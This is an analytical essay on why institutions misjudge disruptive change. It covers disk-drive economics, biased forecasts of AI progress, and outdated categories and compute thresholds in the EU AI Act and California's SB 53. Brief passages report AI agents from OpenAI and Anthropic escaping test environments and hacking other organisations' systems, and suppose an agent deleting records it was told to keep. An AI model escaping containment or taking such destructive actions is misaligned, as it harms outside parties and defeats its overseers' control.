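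Christensen once mistook a sensible decision to reject a technology for a failure to see its importance. He and Bower wrote that disk drive companies were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drive in an "eerily familiar" way. When Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, disagreed in public, they replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". Marks was right. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, by 2015 the larger drives dominated the industry and nobody made the 1.8-inch one. Incumbents give much the same reasons for rejecting a technology whether it later succeeds or disappears, so the rejection alone is poor evidence of a mistake.

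The theory has done better in some other tests. Christensen and colleagues report that predictions he published with co-authors in 2004 were consistent with later events in four of six industries. In another test, researchers who did not know the outcomes used the theory to predict, with statistically significant success, which of 48 ventures at the chipmaker Intel would survive. Business students also became better at this task after a basic lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues concede that the student sample was small and that a venture's survival is a crude proxy for market leadership. Together, the tests suggest that the mechanism is real but operates in full much less often than Christensen's books imply.

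### Delay without any failure of foresight

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, re-examined the disk drive industry to find out how much of the incumbents' delay made financial sense. Only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next size of drive, and those that did were roughly two years behind the newcomers.

Mitsuru Igami, an economist then at Yale, considered three forces. The first is cannibalisation, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its old one:

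$$\text{gain from launching} = \text{new profit} - \text{old profit lost} - \text{cost of launching}$$

Suppose an incumbent expects $100 million from its old drive over the next few years. A new drive would cost $40 million to launch and earn $80 million, but it would take $50 million from the old one. A newcomer has no old drive, so it would gain $40 million by launching. The incumbent would lose $10 million, so it waits.

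The second force, preemption, pushes the other way. If the incumbent could keep the newcomer out by launching first, it would end up with $90 million. If it waited and the newcomer launched, it would have only the $50 million left from the old drive. Waiting is therefore best only while no rival is likely to launch.

The third force is the cost of innovation, which might be higher for an incumbent because its established practices are hard to change, or lower because it has more experience.

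Igami (2013), in a draft of *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, separates the three forces by studying the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. From this he worked out what each drive cost to make and how much firms would earn with any given number of competitors. He then estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms entered the market, adopted the new drive or quit. Finally, he simulated the industry's history with one force removed. To remove cannibalisation, for example, he split each incumbent into two independent businesses, one selling old drives and the other free to develop new ones.

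In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. Preemption narrowed the gap, which in the draft grew by 59% without it. Innovating also cost incumbents less than half as much as it cost newcomers, which counts against the idea that they were too clumsy to adapt. (Igami warns that the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and that they may have been better at the innovation itself.)

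The firms in Igami's model form accurate expectations about how the industry will develop, but they still delay. If real firms were like this, a better forecast would have given them no new information, and their delay would have been rational.

The same assumption limits what the 57% figure can show. The model assumes that nobody misjudges the future, so it can't measure how much misjudgement there was. If some managers held back because they underrated the 3.5-inch drive, the model would have attributed their delay to something else. The result shows that incentives could account for most of the gap, but not that they did.

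An institution can have reasons not to act on a change and also lack the competence to do so. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, studied the photolithographic aligner industry, where Kasper failed. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental innovation, as economic theory predicts. When they tried to exploit radical innovation, their research was significantly less productive than the newcomers'.

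Her evidence on productivity is more direct than her evidence on incentives. According to AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, a summary of the study, all the innovations were incremental in the economic sense, and some were radical only in what they required of an organisation. The study therefore can't show how incumbents would have treated an innovation that threatened to wipe out their existing sales. Still, stronger incentives might not have been enough, because the study found that these firms got less for their money.

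### Incentives in AI

The leading AI companies show little sign of the delay that Igami studied. Each expects its rivals to release better models whatever it does, so it has a strong reason to preempt them, even if its new model takes customers from its old one.

Christensen's mechanism is more likely to hold back safety work. Customers pay for an agent that finishes their work. A system that stops the agent from harming outsiders protects people who are not customers, and a proposal to build one has to compete for engineers with features that buyers have requested. The 5.25-inch drive was in roughly the same position in 1981, but it eventually found a market, and the firms that had neglected it suffered. Some buyers do care about safety, and a bank might refuse to use an agent that nobody monitors. But if the harm falls mostly on people who never bought the product, companies that neglect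 safety work may face no similar correction.

Companies also gain from advertising what their models can do and lose from admitting specific hazards. Suppose a company learns, a week before a launch, that its new agent occasionally deletes records it was told to keep. Disclosing this would reduce sales and perhaps delay the launch. Keeping quiet would hurt the company only if there were an accident and someone traced it to the known fault. Staff could fully understand the problem and still have a reason to call it minor.

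Still, companies won't always play down danger. Investors can take a warning that future models could break into a bank's network as a sign that the company expects to build very capable models. A company therefore risks little by issuing general warnings, and they are weak evidence that it would be candid about a fault in the product it is selling now.

Governments have their own version of the preemption problem. *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (Reuters, November 2026) quoted President Donald Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. Someone who believes the risks are real could still set that condition. One remark is weak evidence of what drives policy, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If a safeguard slows one country by six months and its rival does not adopt it, the first country takes the whole delay but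 gets only part of the protection, since the rival's models can cause harm across borders.

Better foresight could make governments less willing to adopt safeguards. A government that expects AI to matter little has little reason to worry if a rival leads. Once forecasters convince it that AI will soon determine military or economic power, it has more reason to fear coming second and to delay safeguards that might slow it down. A credible agreement with the rival would change this incentive in a way that a more accurate forecast would not. Regulators may also have other reasons not to act, including regulatory capture, in which their decisions favour the firms they regulate.

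### Telling blindness from unwillingness

From outside, an institution that does not see a danger looks much like one that sees it and holds back, because neither does anything. Private evidence can often separate them:

| Evidence | If the institution did not see the change | If it saw the change and held back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff describe the new system as a version of the old one | Staff describe the danger accurately, then discuss costs or rivals |
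| Private forecasts | They are as calm as the public statements | They are more alarming than the public statements |
| Spending | There is no preparation, or money goes to the wrong problem | The institution protects itself but not the public |
| A new penalty for inaction | Little changes until someone explains the danger | Action follows quickly, without any new information |

None of these signs is conclusive. A memo warning of the danger may show only that one employee saw it, and an institution that does nothing after a new penalty may be unable to act, like the law schools and post offices. Documents also become less reliable when staff expect outsiders to read them.

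Even so, the signs help distinguish blindness from unwillingness in the historical cases. Established aligner makers spent heavily on the next generation of machines, which suggests they were willing to act. In disk drives, some senior managers wanted to enter the new markets but their companies still funded other things, which suggests the problem wasn't blindness, at least at the top. The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest blindness more than unwillingness, because even in private its officials rarely connected housing to a wider collapse.

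The public record is less conclusive for AI. Companies with safety frameworks can hardly claim they never thought of dangerous abilities, but a company can foresee a category of danger and still miss a particular case. Anthropic's failure to cover agents in its safety training may be an example. The company looked for the harmful behaviour, published what it found and changed its training, which would be surprising if it had known about the gap and preferred to leave it.

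Spending is just as ambiguous, because organisations that have not paid for interactive tests of AI agents may have missed the need for them or may have hoped that someone else would pay. A budget request that a manager rejected would help show which, especially if it included the reason for the tests. Nobody has published a collection of such records from AI companies comparable to the Fed's transcripts.

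Outsiders can see how a company responds to a new penalty without access to its files. Suppose a company has said for a year that it can't monitor its agents while they run, and a new law then makes it pay for the damage they do. If the company starts monitoring them within a month, it probably knew how all along. If it hires specialists and still struggles a year later, its earlier excuse was probably true.

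## Why forecasts of AI progress have run slow

An institution that sees a change coming and is willing to act still has to judge how much time it has. Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI progress to take longer than it did, particularly on benchmarks. Some of the reasons are specific to AI, but people were bad at projecting compounding growth long before language models existed.

### Guessing how fast things grow

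In the 1970s, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and his colleagues showed people short series of numbers and asked them to estimate intuitively how each would continue. One series went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches 22,026 five steps later, but people's estimates were far lower.

They seemed to use only a small part of the growth rate, according to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, which summarises the original experiment of 1975. If a series grows at a rate *b*, then after *n* more steps:

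$$\text{true value} = \text{last number} \times e^{bn} \qquad\qquad \text{estimate} \approx \text{last number} \times e^{\beta bn}$$

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account. The full model has a second constant, which was usually close to 1. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above *b* is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would estimate about 400 instead of 22,026. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

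Jones (1984) pointed out in *Perception of inflation* that nobody had told participants in the early experiments what rule produced the numbers, so their answers were not strictly wrong. Gideon Keren fixed this flaw in a later experiment. He told Canadian participants that an object's price had risen from $0.61 to $3.00 in the last four years, that inflation was 70% a year, and that it would stay at that rate. The correct price 13 years later was $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70.

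Jones thought people were extending a simpler, quadratic curve, which would give $55.40. Experience seems to have helped. Keren's Israeli participants, who had recently lived through high inflation, gave answers above the quadratic curve, though still below the true figures. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that more data did not help.

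Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does little to prevent the error. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked Swiss university students to imagine a country with 974 infections, growing by 26% a day. After 30 days it would have about a million. The median answer was 15,000, even though 83% of these students believed that most of the others had guessed too low. A second group was given the same growth rate, worded as infections doubling every three days. Their median answer was 256,000, which is 17 times as high but still only a quarter of the true number.

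### Solar power

Professional forecasters can underestimate compounding growth even though they have computers to calculate it. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, did so with solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected about 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016.

Growing from 23 to 244 gigawatts in 21 years would have required adding about 10.5 gigawatts a year on average. The world did it in seven years, with capacity growing about 40% a year, or doubling every two years. For years afterwards, the agency's outlooks started from the new, higher capacity but still projected roughly level annual installations, which implied linear growth while actual capacity was compounding.

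The agency has said that its scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not forecasts. That defence is reasonable for any one outlook, but less convincing for a long run of outlooks that all erred in the same direction, because by then the agency had good evidence that its method left something out. The repeated error suggests a structural problem, though it doesn't show whether the fault lay in the model, its cost assumptions or the rule about which policies to count.

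### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Researchers learned to identify them in a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites that tournament as proof that tracking accuracy works. It also reports that in contests the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than any other group. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

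A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to predict threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

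| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| AI reached its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI reached its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI reached its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
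| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier penalty, the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the olympiad:

$$\text{superforecasters: } (1 - 0.023)^2 \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{experts: } (1 - 0.086)^2 \approx 0.84$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Both groups scored very badly on this question, but their scores understate how much they differed. The experts thought the result almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

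The four questions were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised the scores on all of them. Multiplying the four probabilities together, which gives 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, could therefore understate how likely each group thought the combined outcome was. A superforecaster could have thought that AI would probably progress slowly, but that if it progressed quickly it would do all four things. That person could consistently have given the whole set a probability of up to 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

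Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent observations a group of related ones is worth. If there are *k* questions and each pair has a correlation of ρ:

$$\text{effective number of questions} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Four questions with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the four misses probably amount to one or two large surprises. Steinhardt's contests also add less evidence than they seem to, because they covered some of the same years and included MATH.

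Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts had nearly identical accuracy, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

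Superforecasters may have had trouble with AI partly because they distrust dramatic predictions, a habit that usually works. Two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did at least as well as individual forecasters in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not occur and about things that change slowly. Forecasters who build a good record on such questions learn to distrust dramatic predictions. This habit would resemble that of Kasper's engineers, who had good reasons to blame processing error until the machine changed. But the tournament did not test this explanation, and a general distrust of dramatic predictions fits badly with the forecasts for carbon capture.

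### Forecasts since 2025

Some forecasters learned from these mistakes, but in the following years AI still progressed faster than most of them predicted. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

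Todd's own forecasts are among the most useful in the review because he expected faster progress than most and still underestimated it. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

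Nearly everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a bigger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and its performance on unsolved problems.

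He gives two other reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what early gains on a benchmark meant. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects another two points every six months predicts 12% after two more years. If the score instead keeps doubling every six months, it reaches 64%. Expecting constant gains when a score is doubling is close to the mistake people made in Wagenaar's experiments, although a benchmark score can't double for long because it is capped at 100%.

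Exponential growth bias does not explain every miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. One question was about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey began, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling roughly every seven months. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

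The experts had allowed eight months for a rise that mostly happened within three weeks. Compounding makes little difference over so short a time, so the bias is a poor explanation. They either used too low a growth rate or did not allow for a jump. They may also have started from an outdated number, because a model can exist for some time before anyone publishes its results.

Superforecasters no longer gave the slowest forecasts in this survey. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

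In a survey from early 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on a benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, while experts said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many of the superforecasters thought such a win would mean little. Many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps a great deal, and with so many AI systems entered, one might win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but both objections are reasonable. By July, AI systems were about level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the results did not show any system clearly ahead.

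Todd's review is not a random sample of forecasts, and the correlation problem applies to it too. If AI research sped up in 2025, that alone would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all look slow. But the review covers a different period from the 2022 tournament, and forecasts in both tended to underestimate progress.

### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

The best evidence that people can forecast AI comes from a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results:

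| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

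The survey's forecasters greatly underestimated progress on Cybench and somewhat underestimated it on OSWorld, but they overestimated it on SWE-Bench Verified and were almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. Some of them had help on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers added the new scores several weeks after the survey opened. Even so, their 40% forecast for the end of 2025 was better than Todd's later forecast of 32% for the end of 2026.

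The survey's respondents were unusual, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance, so the survey doesn't support the conclusion that believers in fast progress make better forecasts.

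The short horizon probably helped AI Digest's participants, who had to look only one year ahead, while those in the 2022 tournament had to look up to three. Suppose a capability doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes seven. The forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 14 after three. Both groups could therefore have misjudged the rate of progress equally badly and still ended up with very different records.

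There is some evidence against this explanation. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Of these, 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

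The forecasts showed no overall bias, but only because underestimates and overestimates cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies.

Prieto doubts this reading, because some of the indicators had little to do with AI. One measured the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT had made much difference to the economy. Revenue, by contrast, has since exceeded forecasts. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion.

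Two other sets of forecasts have held up better than those from the 2022 tournament. In 2016, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their broad record "just right". *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was only somewhat too fast, though many readers had thought it wildly aggressive. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of its pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast, while the company's valuation fell short.

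The bias towards slow forecasts therefore seems real but narrower than Todd's title implies. It is strongest for benchmark scores more than a year ahead, and among forecasters who don't work on AI. An agency could reasonably correct for it when estimating how soon a model will pass a particular test, but would have much less reason to assume that other changes will come early. Forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, and Todd thinks they were right.

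### From capability to risk

A forecaster who underestimated what AI can do has not necessarily underestimated how dangerous it is. If a catastrophe can happen only once AI has some dangerous ability, its probability has two parts:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{ability}) \times P(\text{catastrophe, given the ability})$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will be able to attack a power grid unaided by 2030, and a 1% chance that this ability, if it arrives, would lead to a catastrophe by then. The total risk is 0.1%. If the ability arrives next year, that person should raise their estimate of the total risk tenfold, to 1%. They would still think the ability has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, though someone else might put that chance at 30%. It depends on who has access to the model, how good the defences are and whether anyone wants to carry out the attack,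 and benchmarks don't measure these things.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had little relationship to their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test. It used only 38 questions, many of which had nothing to do with AI, and forecasting a benchmark three years ahead may take different skills from forecasting a catastrophe by 2100. The result does not show whether the worried or the calm forecasters are right, but it does mean that a government cannot decide whose views on human extinction to adopt by checking who was right about the mathematical olympiad.

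One of AI Digest's questions came closer to measuring risk. Forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Epoch AI explains that many forecasters had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training. They had underestimated a dangerous ability, and anyone who relied on their forecasts would have had less time to prepare. But the rating describes what a model can do, not how likely someone is to use it to cause mass harm.

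People can disagree enormously about that estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute asked them to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. A sceptic who already expects very capable AI this century must think it would almost never cause such a catastrophe, so another surprising test score should barely move their estimate. A serious accident that existing safeguards failed to contain should move it much more.

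## Laws and thresholds that sort AI by outdated categories

Even with an accurate forecast, a government has to write rules that specify which AI systems they cover. A company and a court must be able to reach the same answer from facts they can check, and "dangerous AI" is too vague for that. Drafters therefore choose something measurable that accompanies the danger in the products they know, such as what a system is for or how much computing power was used to train it.

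Suppose a law requires a special licence for any moped with an engine larger than 50 cubic centimetres, because bigger engines go faster. This works while mopeds burn petrol. But an electric motor has no cylinders to measure, so on a literal reading, the rider of an electric moped that can do 90 km/h wouldn't need the licence.

A misclassification is harder to correct in a law than in a company. Kasper's engineers could have changed their minds about Canon's machine at any time, but an official who sees that a rule no longer fits still has to apply it, and so would any replacement. The error is part of the rule, so it persists even if everyone in the agency knows about it.

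### What a regulator can do when its rules stop fitting

*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) compares how two American agencies handled technologies that their rules did not anticipate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had to decide what to do about software, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide what to do about the internet. Both began with what legal scholars call threats, meaning nonbinding guidance, warnings and public statements about what an agency might do.

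Threats appeal to agencies when a technology is changing quickly, because they are much easier to drop than regulations are to repeal. The FCC soon turned its threats into binding rules and enforced them. The FDA issued a draft policy on software in 1987, never made it final, and withdrew it in 2005. Cortez concludes that agencies should use threats only briefly, before adopting binding rules, and that the FDA came to rely on them as a "long-term crutch".

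According to Cortez, an agency that fears regulating too early has other options, including timing rules and alternative methods of enforcement. For example, it could write a binding rule that expires after three years unless someone renews it. A mistake would do less lasting damage, and the expiry date would force the agency to look at the technology again. A comparison of two agencies shows that waiting and permanent regulation are not the only choices, though it can't show that binding rules would have served the FDA better.

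Regulators also have to decide how a new rule should treat newcomers. In *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption*, Biber, Light and colleagues (2017) recommend neutrality between incumbents and innovators by default. A city can favour Airbnb by licensing hotels but leaving spare-room rentals unregulated, or favour hotels by applying every hotel rule to those rentals. AI laws often deliberately depart from neutrality by exempting small companies.

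### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and organised it by use. The draft would ban a few uses, such as public authorities scoring citizens, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. Chatbot providers would have to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine. Most other software would face no new obligations.

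This scheme assumes that a system has an intended purpose that its maker can state in advance, but a general-purpose model can both mark exams and write computer code. The proposal had no separate rules for such models. Its closest provision was a request in the preamble that suppliers of components, including "pre-trained models", cooperate with the companies that built regulated systems. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose model, ten months earlier, but few people outside the field were using it.

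The EU's member governments began discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The first position they agreed on, in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, kept the old categories. It would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that people might use in high-risk ways. In June 2023 the European Parliament instead proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models, regardless of how people used them.

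The final law, which the EU adopted in 2024, keeps the categories based on use and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, and report serious incidents.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). By the time the EU could enforce its corrected categories, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's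 release, the leading companies were selling agents.

### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped agent

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market". The exemption seems sensible for most software, which can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory until someone releases it, but it fits AI agents less well. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

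By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), some lawyers argue that the law does not apply because the agents were undergoing tests, and testing before release is exempt.

One reply is that the exemption does not apply to testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's computers is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accident well. A better reply is that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The duty may still not cover a model that a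 company never releases, because the company might never become subject to it. A company that tests a model it already sells, however, can hardly say that the test came before release.

I'd guess the Commission finds at least one of these replies convincing. 

On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Even if the Commission wins, the dispute shows how an exemption can preserve an old assumption in an otherwise updated law. The drafters added a chapter for the new kind of model but kept an exemption that treats danger to outsiders as beginning at release.

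California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, had a similar gap in its accident-reporting rules. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the state concluded that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Developers must report losing control of a model if this causes death or bodily injury. That test suits cars or medicines, but a hacked website injures nobody. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the incident.

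### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers who give up on sorting AI by use need some other way to decide which models deserve attention. The usual answer is a compute threshold, a rule that applies once a model's training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A standard approximation for a language model is:

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{words or word-pieces of training text}$$

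The parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model with 400 billion of them, trained on 15 trillion word-pieces, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put it above the EU's main threshold and below California's:

| Rule | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes systemic risk, so the developer has the extra duties to test, reduce dangers and report incidents |
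| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The model is a "frontier model", and the developer must publish a report when it releases one |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer must also publish a safety framework |

The reasoning behind these figures is that models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Such training is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most start-ups. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue test, originally set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

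The thresholds reflected the technology of the time. When the EU's institutions agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, the Commission said this would cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and probably Google's Gemini. The American figure comes from President Joe Biden's October 2023 order, issued when no publicly known model had used 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

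### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

A compute threshold assumes that a given amount of training buys roughly a given level of ability. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, the operations needed to match an old model after *t* years are:

$$\text{operations needed} = \frac{\text{original operations}}{g^{\,t}}$$

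Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. The table applies that to a model that originally needed 10²⁶ operations, and adds a threefold gain to show how much depends on the rate:

| Years later | Operations needed, sixfold gain | Operations needed, threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
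| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. After about 15 months at the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model exactly at California's threshold while staying below the EU's. At the threefold rate, this would take a little over two years.

The true rate probably varies with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The lower rows of the table, which cover smaller runs, may therefore overstate the erosion. But a fixed threshold would keep its meaning for a decade only if they overstated it enormously.

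When California passed SB 53, a guide from the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), warned of the opposite problem. Cheaper computing and growing investment, it said, could push more models over the threshold, so that a law for a few rich companies would gradually cover many others. Both problems can occur at once, because growing spending pushes models that are no longer exceptional over the threshold, while better algorithms let developers build models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind without reaching it.

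There is now evidence of capable models below the threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in a December 2026 discussion of how to measure progress.

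If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, most of those models are not "frontier models" in California, although some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic may still be covered, because under the definitions the California Department of Technology sets out, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. It would then still have company-wide duties, but the duties attached to each frontier model would not apply to its smaller models. Many of those could still exceed the EU's threshold.

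SB 53 counts the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This was sensible because Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training. But they also report large gains from letting a model use more computing while it answers. A count of training operations leaves out that computing, as well as the tools that turn a chat system into an agent, such as access to a bank account.

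### Measuring something closer to ability

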